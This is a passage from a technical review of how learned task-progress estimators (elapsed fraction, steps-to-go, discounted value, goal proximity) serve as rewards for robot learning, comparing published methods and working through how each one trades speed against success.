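Zhao and colleagues' method, UR-VC, computes the average directly, without a new model. For each frame, it finds the most similar image in each of the other recordings, considering only images whose time label is within 0.3 of the frame's own. It then drops poor matches and averages the labels of the rest. For example, if the cloth wrinkles again at time 0.6 and the matching images in three other recordings are labeled 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, the corrected progress is 0.40.

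The correction was tested on 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes. About 98% of frames had a close match in another recording. At 13.4% of frames, corrected progress fell by more than 0.02 over about 1.7 seconds. Raw time labels never fall, so they would count all of these moments as progress. Without a record of true progress, nobody knows how many of the falls were real setbacks and how many came from bad matches.

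Over whole recordings, the corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, partly because each correction was limited to 0.3. An overall correlation like this reveals little about a reward, because two sets of labels can agree almost perfectly over a whole recording and still disagree about whether a particular action helped.

The robot results are encouraging but limited. Zhao and colleagues trained one policy with markers from the corrected labels and one without markers, then gave each 180 attempts at folding short-sleeved garments on six table surfaces. The policy with markers succeeded 142 times (78.9%), and the policy without them succeeded 131 times (72.8%). This gap could well be due to chance, and 8 of the 11 extra successes came on one tablecloth. They did not train a policy on raw time labels, so the experiment can't show that any improvement came from correcting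 the labels.

### Waiting counted as work

A model that sees the video so far can also fit time labels by working out how long the attempt has lasted. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, measured how much can be inferred from elapsed time alone. They used two simulated tasks in which a robot repeats a movement a set number of times and then presses a button. In PickXtimes it picks up a cube and puts it down, and in SwingXtimes it carries the cube back and forth.

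A simple lookup table that used only the step number to predict how many repetitions the demonstrator had completed was right 89% of the time on PickXtimes and 80% on SwingXtimes. Always guessing the most common count was right 47% and 42% of the time. On real robots, the table was right 92% and 93% of the time in two collections of regular recordings with three repetitions each, and 62% and 75% of the time in larger and more varied collections.

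Zhang and An then tested what a policy trained on such demonstrations does when the robot stands still. The policy's memory held 32 frames spread evenly over the attempt so far, each with a time stamp. They paused the robot twice for five seconds, which changed nothing in the scene. In a control condition, the robot paused in the same way, but the frames from the pause never entered its memory and the time stamps didn't advance. The table shows successes in 50 attempts:

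| Condition | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 47 | 44 |
| Two pauses | 16 | 10 |
| Two pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | 47 |

Nearly all the failures were early stops, in which the robot pressed the button before it had done enough repetitions. When the task called for two or more repetitions, no attempt with visible pauses succeeded. Changing only the time stamps had a similar effect. On PickXtimes, a clock running at 1.5 times normal speed cut successes to 18, and every failure was an early stop. A clock running at half speed mostly produced extra repetitions.

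A policy trained without time stamps still fell from 42 successes to 21 on PickXtimes and from 47 to 14 on SwingXtimes, because the frames from the pause took up room in its memory. Adding pauses to the training recordings didn't help and made the policy worse at counting. Collapsing each uneventful stretch of memory into a single frame recovered at least half of the lost successes, but the method that detected those stretches relied on information from the simulator that a real robot wouldn't have.

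These were policies that copy demonstrations, tested with scripted pauses in simulation, not progress estimators. However, an estimator fitted to t/T would benefit more from a time cue than they did, since elapsed time is what it has to predict. If it learns to use one, a difference reward will reward the robot for standing still. *ReWiND* guards against this by giving its model the position of the first frame only. The policy without time stamps suggests that this may not be enough, because a model can also infer elapsed time from a long run of nearly identical frames.

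Ye and colleagues argue that their monitor doesn't count steps, since a step counter would have fitted the mirrored recordings perfectly. But the images contradicted the labels in those recordings. In ordinary recordings, the images and the elapsed time both match the labels, so a model can use either. Pausing the robot would test more directly whether the monitor counts steps.

### What the reward pays for

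The two routes that share a first step illustrate the reward an agent gets from a perfect elapsed-fraction estimator. The fast route takes 5 steps and succeeds 70% of the time, while the safe route takes 11 steps and succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose the agent receives the difference reward, and a failed last step leaves the progress estimate unchanged.

The first step earns 1/5 = 0.20 if it leads into the fast route and 1/11 ≈ 0.09 if it leads into the safe one, even though the agent has done the same thing in both cases. The reward is higher on the fast route only because demonstrators who took it finished sooner.

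Without discounting, the expected totals are

fast: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.94

safe: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10/11 ≈ 0.995.

The safe route earns only 0.055 more reward, even though its success rate is 25 points higher. A failed attempt on the fast route still earns 0.80, because the agent has used four fifths of the usual time when it fails. Noise in a real estimator could easily hide such a small gap.

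With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, the fast route earns about 0.89 and the safe route 0.86, so the agent learns to take the fast one. With elapsed fractions, the agent switches to the fast route when γ falls below about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for a plain success reward. The estimator therefore adds an incentive for speed beyond the one the designers set through γ.

Using the progress value itself as the reward at every step has the opposite effect. The total undiscounted reward is then 2.94 for the fast route and about 6.0 for the safe route. The safe route's total is higher mainly because the route is longer, and an equally long route that succeeded less often would receive nearly as much.

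A difference reward based on elapsed fractions can make the wrong action optimal, even without discounting. In the earlier plug example, waiting is better than pushing under this reward whenever the held plug scores above 0.86. If demonstrators spent the last twentieth of their time pushing the plug in, the held plug scores 0.95. The quicker the decisive move, the smaller its reward, however difficult the move is. Using exact shaping alongside a true success reward removes the problem.

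Whether the agent loses credit for undoing its work depends on what the recordings contain. Cloth that wrinkles again resembles cloth from earlier in other recordings, so a good estimator can lower the score. A cup on the floor may have no counterpart in any successful recording. If so, there is no average elapsed fraction for the model to learn for that scene, and its output is unreliable.

The same gap appears when a robot slides a box into place but every demonstrator lifted it, because no recording has a time label for a sliding box. The estimator might score the slide by how close the box is to its destination, or treat it as the start of the task because the box hasn't left the table, and the labels don't determine which.

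## Progress as time left to the goal

An estimator can instead learn from the same recordings to predict T − t, the number of steps the demonstrator still had to take at step t. This label isn't divided by the recording's length, so a slow start doesn't change the labels of later steps. Suppose two operators are each 20 steps from putting a cup on a shelf, but one took 30 steps to reach that point and the other took 300. Their elapsed-fraction labels are 0.6 and 0.94, but their steps-to-go labels are both 20.

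Measuring progress by the number of steps left requires specifying who is taking the steps and what the count should be if the robot never reaches the goal. Both questions are easier to overlook when progress is expressed as a fraction.

### Three quantities with one name

Researchers use "steps-to-go", "time-to-go" and "distance to the goal" for three different quantities. The easiest to learn is the average number of steps that successful demonstrators still needed,

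E_μ[T − t | h_t, the attempt succeeds].

This average includes the demonstrators' pauses and detours. Like the elapsed fraction, it leaves out the attempts that failed.

The shortest path is the smallest number of steps that could lead to the goal, so it doesn't depend on any policy. An expected cost with a failure penalty counts every attempt a policy makes and adds a fixed amount C for each failure.

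The two routes from the earlier example show how these differ. The counts start just after the shared first step:

| Quantity | Fast route (70% success) | Safe route (95% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps-to-go of successful demonstrators | 4 | 10 |
| Shortest path | 4 | 10 |
| Expected steps plus failure penalty | 4 + 0.3C | 10 + 0.05C |

The first two rows agree only because these demonstrators never waste a step. If they had paused for 8 steps on the fast route, its steps-to-go would be 12 and the safe route would look closer to the goal, even though the shortest path would still be 4 steps.

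Only the last row includes success rates. Under the first two, the fast route would rank ahead even if it worked one time in a thousand. With a penalty of C steps for failure, the safe route has the lower expected total when 10 + 0.05C is less than 4 + 0.3C, that is, when C is greater than 24. The safe route takes 6 extra steps and prevents 0.25 failures per attempt, which is 24 extra steps for each failure avoided. C sets how many extra steps the agent should be willing to take to avoid one failure.

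### When failure is permanent

Averaging the steps over all attempts, including failures, doesn't work without a penalty, and work on planning explains why. In a stochastic shortest path problem, each action has a cost and an uncertain result, and the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops that assumption. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of an agent acting under uncertainty.) A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, such as when a robot has dropped a cup and can't reach the floor to pick it up.

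If each step has a cost of 1, a robot stuck in a dead end has an infinite total cost because it never finishes. Any chance of this, however small, makes the expected cost infinite. If dropping a cup is a dead end, a policy that drops one cup in a thousand therefore has the same expected cost as a policy that drops nine in ten. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) defines the accumulated cost only on paths that reach the goal. An estimator trained only on successful recordings is likewise limited to those paths.

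Real episodes have a time limit, which keeps the total finite but can act as an unintended penalty for failure. If the clock keeps running after a failure and the limit is 100 steps, a failure on the fast route adds 95 steps, and the safe route takes far fewer steps on average. With a limit of 20 steps, the same failure adds only 15, and the fast route takes fewer steps on average. If the episode ends as soon as the robot fails, the failure adds no steps.

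Kolobov and colleagues propose two ways to handle dead ends. The first is to set a finite penalty for failure. In their example, someone has an expensive ticket to a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap connecting flight might not. Missing the concert loses no more than the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is a reasonable gamble. The second is for cases such as climbing Everest, where no finite penalty seems right. The planner first maximises the chance of reaching the goal, then chooses between tied policies by their average cost over successful attempts. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the cost of a failed attempt up to the moment when the goal becomes impossible.

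With a finite dead-end penalty, a state with a slim chance of success can have a higher expected total penalty than a dead end, because the agent accumulates step penalties while trying and then usually incurs the dead-end penalty too. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and take the dead-end penalty once the expected total from continuing reaches that amount. A robot in training can do something similar by failing on purpose. If each step adds a penalty of 1 and the goal is 40 steps away, knocking the cup off the table gives a lower total unless the dead-end penalty exceeds about 40. That threshold is still much better than the 740 in the earlier example, where the penalty at every step was the number of steps to go.

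Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty for failure gives the same best policies as putting success first. Below that threshold, a good success rate isn't guaranteed. In their example, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3. The researchers know of no principled way to choose the penalty, although a guess of 500 was high enough for all their test problems.

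The threshold can be very large. If a careful policy needs 1,000 more steps to raise its success rate by 0.1 percentage points, the penalty has to exceed 1,000,000. A network that must predict values on that scale may be too imprecise to capture the differences of ten or twenty steps that distinguish one action from another.

### Practising against the demonstrators' clock

Ghasemipour and colleagues trained robots using the number of steps successful demonstrators had left to reach the goal, with no penalty for failure. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, and fine-tuned it on recordings to choose the demonstrator's next action and predict how many steps remained until a stated goal. The goal was always something that happened later in the same recording, so every label was a finite number of steps. The model outputs a probability for each possible number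 of steps, and d is the average of that distribution.

One copy of the model then practised while a frozen copy scored it. The reward for each step was

r = d(now) − d(next).

If the predicted time falls from 40 steps to 37, the robot gets a reward of 3. The task counted as complete when the frozen copy's prediction d fell to a very small threshold s. This worked much better than training the model to predict success separately as a yes-or-no label. Episodes also ended at a time limit or when a person stopped them. After each batch of episodes, training made each action more or less likely according to the discounted rewards that followed it.

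The predictions can reflect setbacks that elapsed time does not. In a simulated task, one robot arm holds a socket while the other inserts a peg. When the robot dropped the peg, d rose, and it stayed high after the robot picked the peg up again because the new grip was at the wrong angle for insertion. When the robot dropped the peg a second time, d fell because the robot now had a chance to grip it properly. A hand-written rule that penalized every drop would have scored the second one wrongly.

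Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the reward as exact shaping plus the small (1 − γ) term described earlier. That term is higher in states from which the demonstrators finished quickly. The researchers expect the learner to become more efficient than the demonstrators while staying in situations the demonstrators handled well. This gives the robot some protection against drifting into scenes its estimator was not trained on. The term also lowers the reward in situations the demonstrators handled clumsily, even after the learner has become good at them.

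They tested the idea on a simulated point that moves across a plane to a target. In the demonstrations, which were deliberately poor, the point visited five other places before heading for the target. A policy that copied the demonstrations made the same detours. After practising with the steps-to-go reward, it took nearly direct paths, although it never received a true success reward. This is probably because d depended on the point's position and the target, not on which places the point had already visited. Points near the target were often on the last leg of a demonstration, so they had fewer steps left on average, and moving straight towards the target therefore reduced d. An estimator that accounted for the number of detours remaining might have rewarded the policy for completing them.

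The main robot tests used LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes blocks around a table according to written instructions. In simulation, spending 10% more robot time on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. On real robots, about 20 hours of practice raised success from roughly 63% to 88%, with about 3% more episodes of the task. In another test, two robots had to push a toy banana, which neither the policy nor the estimator had seen before. The banana spins when pushed in the wrong place. The robots improved from about 63% to 85% in eight hours by learning to push it at the middle or the tips.

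Pushing blocks suits this definition because most mistakes only delay reaching the goal. The main mistake that made the goal unreachable was pushing a block off the table, and a person then put the block back. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that failures that don't appear in the demonstrations are a key difficulty for their estimator. They also found that success rates could peak and then fall with further training, but don't know why.

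The two routes show what could go wrong where failures are permanent. Suppose the estimator is perfect for successful attempts, and a failed last step leaves its prediction at 1 step to go. Without discounting, the difference reward adds up to the fall in d between the start and the end, however long that takes. The safe route then yields 0.25 more on average. With γ = 0.9, as in these experiments, the fast route yields about 3 more. It would still yield more even if the learner never succeeded on it, because most of the reward comes from entering a route on which successful demonstrators had only 4 steps left. The fast route becomes the better choice once γ falls below about 0.994, compared with 0.98 for elapsed fractions and 0.95 for a plain success reward.

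### Putting a price on failure

The company Physical Intelligence included failed attempts and gave them an explicit cost. Its robot model π∗0.6 folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, define the reward as −1 for every step before the end of the episode, then 0 for success or −C for failure. They don't discount, so the value of a situation is

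V = −(expected steps left + C × chance of failure).

A separate model learns to predict V from the camera images and the instruction. A person labels each episode as a success or a failure, and the training target at each moment is the sum of the rewards that followed. Because making an espresso takes longer than folding a T-shirt, Amin and colleagues rescale the values for each task by the length of its longest episode, so they run from −1 to 0.

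The robot doesn't receive V directly as a reward. Amin and colleagues use it to work out whether each stretch of actions was better than expected. For a stretch of N steps, they compute

advantage = −N + V(after) − V(before).

If the predicted cost is 200 before a stretch of 50 steps and 140 after it, the advantage is the drop of 60 minus the 50 steps taken, or 10. If the predicted cost had fallen only to 160, the advantage would be −10. Raising the chance of failure by 5 percentage points lowers the advantage by another 0.05C, however quick the stretch was. The policy then learns from all the recordings, each tagged to show whether the advantage was above a threshold for that task. When the policy runs on the robot, it always gets the positive tag.

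The size of C matters here, as in the two-route example, and so does the length of a step. The robot arms receive 50 commands a second, so if each command counts as a step, a penalty of 24 equals about half a second. Amin and colleagues choose a large C so that failed episodes have low values.

After training on the robots' own attempts, π∗0.6 completed more than twice as many espressos and items of varied laundry per hour, and it failed about half as often on these tasks. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On a simpler task with T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised success above 90%, and the second mostly made the robot faster.

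These results show that the whole system works, but not how much the reward contributed. The robots also had more data than before, and people stepped in to correct mistakes on some tasks. No experiment varied C or replaced steps-to-go with another definition of progress.

One test shows why the success label is needed. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it collar down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Folding the shirt the wrong way up probably takes about as long as folding it correctly, so the robot could not have learned the difference from time alone.

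### Time between frames and time in seconds

*TimeRewarder* avoids predicting the time left to the goal. Its model takes two frames from a recording of length T, at times u and v, and predicts

(v − u)/(T − 1).

The predicted distance is positive if the second frame came later and negative if it came earlier. During practice, the reward for each step is the predicted distance from one frame to the next, plus a bonus for true success. Training on pairs in reverse order gives the model examples of moving away from the goal, even though all the recordings are successes. Without these pairs, performance dropped sharply on tasks that required the robot to pick up a ball or a stick, because the model rewarded failed grasps.

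The method reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten simulated tasks within 200,000 steps of practice per task. It also did better on nine of the ten than a reward that experts wrote by hand for the simulator. Each task had 100 demonstrations from a scripted controller. These probably contain few pauses, which suits a theory that assumes the demonstrator is optimal and every action's result is certain. Under those assumptions, the recorded time left to the goal equals the length of the shortest path to it.

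Without the success bonus, the robot made partial progress but never completed a task in the same amount of practice. *TimeRewarder* also predicts each difference in progress directly instead of subtracting one score from another, so nothing in its design forces the predictions to cancel out when a robot moves away and comes back. A small error in the robot's favour could make that loop worth repeating.

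Dividing by T − 1 also brings back part of the problem with elapsed fractions, because one step is worth about 0.02 in a 50-frame recording but 0.01 in a 100-frame one. *RynnValue* keeps the time left in seconds. Its training data cover more than 7,000 hours of robots, simulations and people filmed from their own viewpoint, with labels taken from timestamps. Since many recordings continue after the task is complete, the researchers first estimate when each one reached its goal.

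*RynnValue* compared its model with others on 976 recordings of attempts that failed, succeeded or fell in between. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a model puts every pair of attempts in the right order and −1 if it reverses them all. The *RynnValue* model averaged 0.704. Robometer, which learned partly from comparisons between attempts, scored 0.655, and a version of Robometer trained only on progress labels scored 0.292.

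The models also differ in their data and design, so that gap can't be attributed entirely to the use of seconds. Changing the order or spacing of *RynnValue*'s training frames had an even larger effect. Its score fell to 0.159 when the frames were always in their original order and to 0.207 when they were evenly spaced in time. In both cases, the model could predict much of the answer without using the content of the images.

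On a real two-armed robot, the researchers used minus the predicted seconds as a potential. The base reward was −1 per step and 0 on success, with a person judging success. They trained policies both through live practice and from a fixed set of recordings. The table gives average success on four tasks, with 20 trials per task:

| Added to the base reward | Live practice | Fixed recordings |
|---|---|---|
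| Nothing | 48.8% | 22.5% |
| Robometer | 52.5% | 63.8% |
| *RynnValue* | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The improvement was smallest when the robot practised putting a box in a drawer and closing it. The estimator's camera images often couldn't show whether the grip was secure, so good and bad positions looked the same.

The base reward has no failure penalty, and the episode ends when a person confirms a failure, so a quick failure can score higher than a slow success. The shaping only partly corrects this. If each reward covers one short burst of movement, an attempt that fails after 5 bursts gets a total base reward of −5, while one that succeeds after 20 gets −19. The researchers scaled the potential by 0.1, so without discounting, the model would have to predict more than 140 seconds to completion in the failed scene for the quick failure to score lower. An explicit penalty would not depend on how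 well the model judges scenes that may have no recorded route to success.

### Shortest paths through many demonstrations

Recorded time includes a demonstrator's hesitation as part of the work. In *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced recorded time with a shortest path that combines the best parts of different recordings.

The PRIME method turns every recorded moment into a point in a graph. It connects each moment to the next one in the same recording, and to moments in other recordings where the robot was in nearly the same position and the camera images look alike. The length of a connection is how far the gripper moved, plus a small amount for opening or closing. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest path from each point to a successful ending, and a neural network learns to predict that path's length from images.

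Suppose one operator lines up a peg well but drifts sideways before inserting it, and another lines it up the same way and inserts it at once. The graph connects the two recordings where they meet, so a path can switch from the first to the second. The remaining distance rises during the drift and falls as the operator corrects it. If the operator stands still, the distance doesn't change. Steps-to-go labels, by contrast, would fall steadily throughout.

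The connections between recordings are useful only if a robot can make the move. Wang and colleagues replayed moves from connections in 20 new recordings on a real arm, and the arm could make more than 99.4% of them. The exceptions involved slight rotations of the object in the gripper.

They then used the estimates to choose which parts of imperfect demonstrations a policy should copy most often. The table shows success in 30 attempts at each task:

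| Training method | Peg in hole | Harder peg in hole | Charger insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all demonstrations equally | 33.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Favour progress by recorded time | 16.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Favour progress by the π∗0.6 method | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Favour progress by shortest path | 73.3% | 70.0% | 50.0% |

The π∗0.6 row combines that system's method of estimating progress with Wang and colleagues' training procedure, so it doesn't test the complete system. The recorded-time row fits the earlier finding that raw time labels favour fast recordings over good actions.

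In simulation, a robot that practised with the shortest-path reward succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 60.8% for a reward based on recorded time and 54.0% for a success signal alone. The advantage over recorded time is uncertain because each reward had three runs and the two progress rewards had a spread of about 6 points.

PRIME measures physical distance rather than counting steps. When Wang and colleagues counted steps instead, by setting the length of every connection to 1, success on the harder peg task fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. A step count treats a tiny adjustment the same as a large movement, so it loses the small differences that matter when a peg is almost in its hole.

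The shortest path also assumes that each move will work again. If one operator got lucky forcing a charger in at an angle, the graph includes that move at its ordinary weight, and nine failed attempts at the same move would not increase it. This is the weakness of the second row in the route table. More demonstrations can make it worse, because each lucky shortcut gives the algorithm another path to find.

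### When speed is worth paying for

The goal in a factory that packs boxes all day is to complete as many boxes per hour as possible. Counting steps suits that goal if failures have little consequence. In 1,000 steps, a robot can make 200 attempts on the fast route, with 140 successes and 60 failures, or about 91 attempts on the safe route, with 86 successes and 5 failures. The fast route is better if the robot can start again at once.

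But if someone has to clear up after each failure, the safe route completes more tasks per hour once the cleanup takes more than about 12 steps. The right penalty therefore depends on how the robot will work, including who resets it and what it might break, so engineers can't just copy the penalty from another task.

Speed and success also overlap when a task has a deadline. Amin and colleagues allowed 200 seconds to make an espresso and 600 to assemble a box, and most of the failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, so a faster robot also succeeded more often. In other cases, rewarding speed can lead a robot to skip useful steps. Suppose a robot takes 8 steps to check the orientation of a plug, which raises its success rate from 90% to 94%. The check improves the expected return only if the penalty for failure exceeds the penalty for 200 steps. If steps-to-go is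 learned from successful demonstrations alone, skipping the check looks like progress because the robot reaches the socket sooner.

A robot may finish quickly by scraping a table or moving fast near a person. This doesn't count as a failure, so the reward favours the shortcut unless someone penalises it. *RynnValue* lists energy, safety and precision among the factors that its time labels leave out. PRIME has a different bias. Before discounting, it doesn't penalise standing still to look at something, but it counts moving the gripper aside for a better view as going backwards.

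When time left to the goal is the whole reward, only the version with a failure penalty can make the policy most likely to succeed the best one, and the penalty must be above the threshold. This penalty is unnecessary when exact shaping is added to a true success reward. The base reward still has to be right, because adding exact shaping to a reward of −1 per step preserves its existing preference for speed.

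As with elapsed fractions, the robot reliably loses credit for undoing its work only if the recordings include similar setbacks. Recordings of successful attempts can't show how much time is left once a cup has rolled out of reach. Amin and colleagues cover such cases by including failed attempts.

When the robot takes a new route to the goal, the predicted time left also depends on whose behavior the model was trained on. If every demonstrator lifted the box, a frozen model may predict a long or meaningless time to completion when the robot slides it. Amin and colleagues retrain their value model after each round of practice, on both the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. If the robot sometimes slides the box and finishes early, the next version of the model can learn that sliding is quick. The robot has to try sliding first, though, and Amin and colleagues note that their system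 explores little beyond human corrections and random variation in its actions.

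## Progress as discounted value

A steps-to-go estimator takes failure into account only if someone adds a penalty for it. A discounted value needs no penalty, because a failed attempt earns nothing. If the task's only reward is 1 for success, the label at step t of a recording of length T is

γ^(T−t) if the attempt succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

As with elapsed fractions, the estimator learns the average label for each scene, which here is

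V(h_t) = (chance of success) × (average of γ^(steps left) over successful attempts).

The discounted value depends on how likely the policy that made the recordings is to succeed and how soon. The value alone doesn't show whether success is unlikely or far away. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.6 could mean certain success in about 51 steps or a 60% chance of immediate success.

V is the chance that the robot would finish the task if, before each remaining step, there were a 1 − γ chance of a power cut ending the attempt. As γ approaches 1, the power cuts disappear and V becomes the plain success probability, as *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* points out. When γ is small, V mostly measures speed. At γ = 0.5, certain success in 10 steps gives a V of about 0.001, while a 1% chance of success in 2 steps gives 0.0025.

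### How the discount factor picks a route

In the two-route example, just after the shared first step, the fast route is worth 0.70γ^4 and the safe route 0.95γ^10. The two values are equal when γ^6 = 0.70/0.95, which gives γ ≈ 0.950.

| γ | Fast route (70% success) | Safe route (95% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.459 | 0.331 |
| 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.569 |
| 0.99 | 0.672 | 0.859 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.950 |

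In this example, γ determines whether the robot learns a route that fails 30% of the time or one that fails 5% of the time, although engineers often treat it as a technical setting to adjust until training is stable.

Each extra step multiplies the value by γ, so γ determines how many extra steps a higher chance of success justifies. At γ = 0.99, doubling the chance of success justifies 69 extra steps. At γ = 0.9, it justifies fewer than 7. Only the ratio of the new chance to the old one matters, so going from 1% to 2% justifies as many extra steps as going from 50% to 100%. Under a fixed failure penalty, the second improvement would be worth 50 times as much as the first.

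A discount factor also means little unless the length of a step is known. Suppose a robot arm receives 50 commands a second and success is 10 seconds away. If γ = 0.99 applies to every command, that success is worth less than 0.007. If it applies once per one-second movement, the same success is worth 0.90.

### Gambles over time

Discounting also favours uncertain finishing times. Suppose a robot can free a tangled cable by unpicking the knot, which always takes 10 steps, or by tugging. Half the time, tugging frees the cable in 2 steps. Otherwise it tightens the knot, and the job takes 18 steps. Both methods always succeed and take 10 steps on average, so success probability and expected steps-to-go rank them equally, but discounted value is higher for tugging.

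At γ = 0.9, tugging is worth (0.9^2 + 0.9^18)/2 = 0.480 and unpicking is worth 0.9^10 = 0.349. Tugging is therefore worth as much as certain success in about 7 steps. Finishing 8 steps early adds 0.461 to the value, while finishing 8 steps late subtracts only 0.199, because each further step of delay lowers the value by less than the one before. At γ = 0.99 the two values are nearly equal, at 0.907 for tugging and 0.904 for unpicking. A factory that needs the cable free within 12 steps would prefer unpicking.

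### Long tasks

At the start of a flawless 1,000-step task, the value with γ = 0.99 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Halfway through, it is still below 0.007, and it passes 0.5 only about 69 steps before the end. A difference reward would therefore total less than 0.01 over the first half of the task, and ordinary errors in a neural network's predictions could easily be larger than that.

With γ = 0.999, the same task starts at 0.37 and reaches 0.61 at the halfway point. Each step still adds very little value. Moving from k + 1 to k steps left raises the value by (1 − γ)γ^k, which is largest when γ = k/(k + 1). At 1,000 steps from the goal, even that γ adds less than 0.0004 per step.

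Researchers usually match γ to the length of the task. Zhang and colleagues, who looked for signs of value inside existing robot policies, used simulated episodes of up to 300 steps, in which most successes took fewer than 150. They chose γ = 0.99 because its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps. A state 100 steps from success still has a value of 0.37.

They computed their labels from the outcomes of finished recordings. The main alternative, bootstrapping, trains the estimate at each step to equal γ times the estimate one step later. Labels from outcomes are noisier, but bootstrapping can become unstable because the model learns from its own predictions.

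### A value that steers a search

Besides serving as reward, discounted values can be used to select training data and to plan. *GR-RL* (2025), which trained a robot to lace shoes, treats the value learned by a critic from sparse reward as task progress and uses it to choose which recorded actions a policy should copy. Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) used a discounted value for planning in *V-VLAPS*. They recorded Octo, an openly available robot policy, attempting simulated LIBERO tasks and labeled each moment with γ^(T−t) or 0, setting γ to 0.99 and counting each chunk of movements as one step. They then trained a small network to predict these labels from Octo's internal representation of the scene.

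To choose the robot's next movement, a search algorithm tries out candidates in the simulator. It favours those to which Octo assigns a high probability, those it has rarely tried, and those that lead to scenes with a high predicted value. This value estimates how well Octo would do if it continued from that scene without search. However, the search reaches scenes that Octo alone might not, and Ren and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation.

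The table shows average success over five groups of tasks, with 100 episodes in each:

| Method | Up to 10 minutes of search | Up to 30 minutes of search |
|---|---|---|
| Search without the value | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Search with the value | 87.4% | 91.6% |

Octo succeeded 60.2% of the time without search, so most of the improvement came from searching. The extra 3.2 points at 30 minutes could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues also didn't test a network trained on shuffled labels, which would have shown whether the learned values were responsible.

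On three of the tasks, 13 of the 15 failures at the shorter limit occurred because the search ran out of time before the robot's first move. The predicted values in these cases lay between −0.01 and 0.02, too close together to guide the search. The network had probably learned that Octo usually fails from these scenes, since Octo on its own failed 63% of the time on this group of tasks and 93% of the raw labels were 0. Ren and colleagues attribute the low values to the distance still left to the goal, but discounting probably isn't the main cause, because their label counts imply that almost every moment of a successful episode in this group had a label above 0.1.

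So many zeros can also lead a network to predict 0 everywhere. Ren and colleagues therefore discarded low labels until they made up half the data, which in this group meant keeping about 1 in 13. As a result, the network's output no longer estimates the true average. Suppose Octo succeeds once in ten attempts from a scene, with the success labeled 0.8 and the failures 0. The true average is 0.08, but after the thinning it is about 0.47. This inflation does little harm in a search that only compares scenes, but a reward based on the same number would be too high when the robot reaches risky positions.

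### Goal proximity

An earlier method, from *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (Lee, Szot and colleagues, 2021), applied the discounted label only to successful demonstrations. It defined goal proximity as δ^(T−t), where δ is a discount factor for the labels, set to 0.95 and separate from the learner's own γ. The agent received no true success reward. Instead, it earned the change in proximity at each step, minus a small penalty in scenes where the predictions of five copies of the model differed.

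Because the demonstrations contain no failures, these labels can't reflect the chance of success. They score the fast route (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81) higher than the safe one (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and would do so for any δ below 1.

While the agent practiced, Lee and colleagues also trained the model to output 0 for every scene in the agent's attempts, including successful ones. This discourages the agent from exploiting unfamiliar scenes that the model overrates. Without these updates, the agent failed to learn to pick up a block with a simulated robot arm.

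The zeros change what the model learns. If a share q of a scene's training examples comes from demonstrations, the average label is q × δ^(T−t). When the agent visits a scene as often as the demonstrators did, the scene's proximity is half the original label. A scene that only the agent visits has a proximity of 0, however close it is to the goal. The reward therefore depends partly on getting closer to the goal and partly on being where the demonstrators were.

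This worked well when the demonstrators took a good route. On the block-picking task, with starting positions that varied more than in the demonstrations, the agent succeeded about 80% of the time. The best competing method, a policy that copied the demonstrators' actions, succeeded about 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried labels that decrease linearly with the number of steps left. The exponential labels did better on most tasks, though often only slightly.

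The difference reward's weakness showed in a task where a simulated hand had to rotate a block. An agent trained with a different proximity-based reward learned an unfamiliar way to do it. In one successful attempt, proximity fell from 0.464 near the start to 0.006 near the end, so a difference reward would have penalized the attempt even though it succeeded.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem for robots that can move more freely than their demonstrators. The method looks for two moments in the agent's attempt where the model's repeated predictions agree closely, then fills in the labels between them. Suppose the agent leaves the demonstrated path 30 steps from the goal and rejoins it 5 steps later, 10 steps from the goal. The moments in between get the labels for 26, 22, 18 and 14 steps left, so each step on the shortcut counts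 as much progress as four demonstrated steps.

On a grid where the demonstrator could not move diagonally, the demonstration took 32 steps. Agents trained with this method averaged 25.2 steps, while agents trained with the original goal-proximity reward never found the diagonal shortcut. In a maze, agents averaged about 100 steps with this method and 113 with the original reward. Adding a time penalty to the original reward barely helped, because it penalizes every step equally and doesn't raise the reward for unfamiliar scenes relative to familiar ones.

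Li and colleagues also tried δ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on the grid, and the average length stayed between 25.0 and 25.2. This is expected when moves are deterministic. The discount factor matters when a faster route is less likely to succeed, and on this grid the shorter route was no riskier.

### A value without discounting

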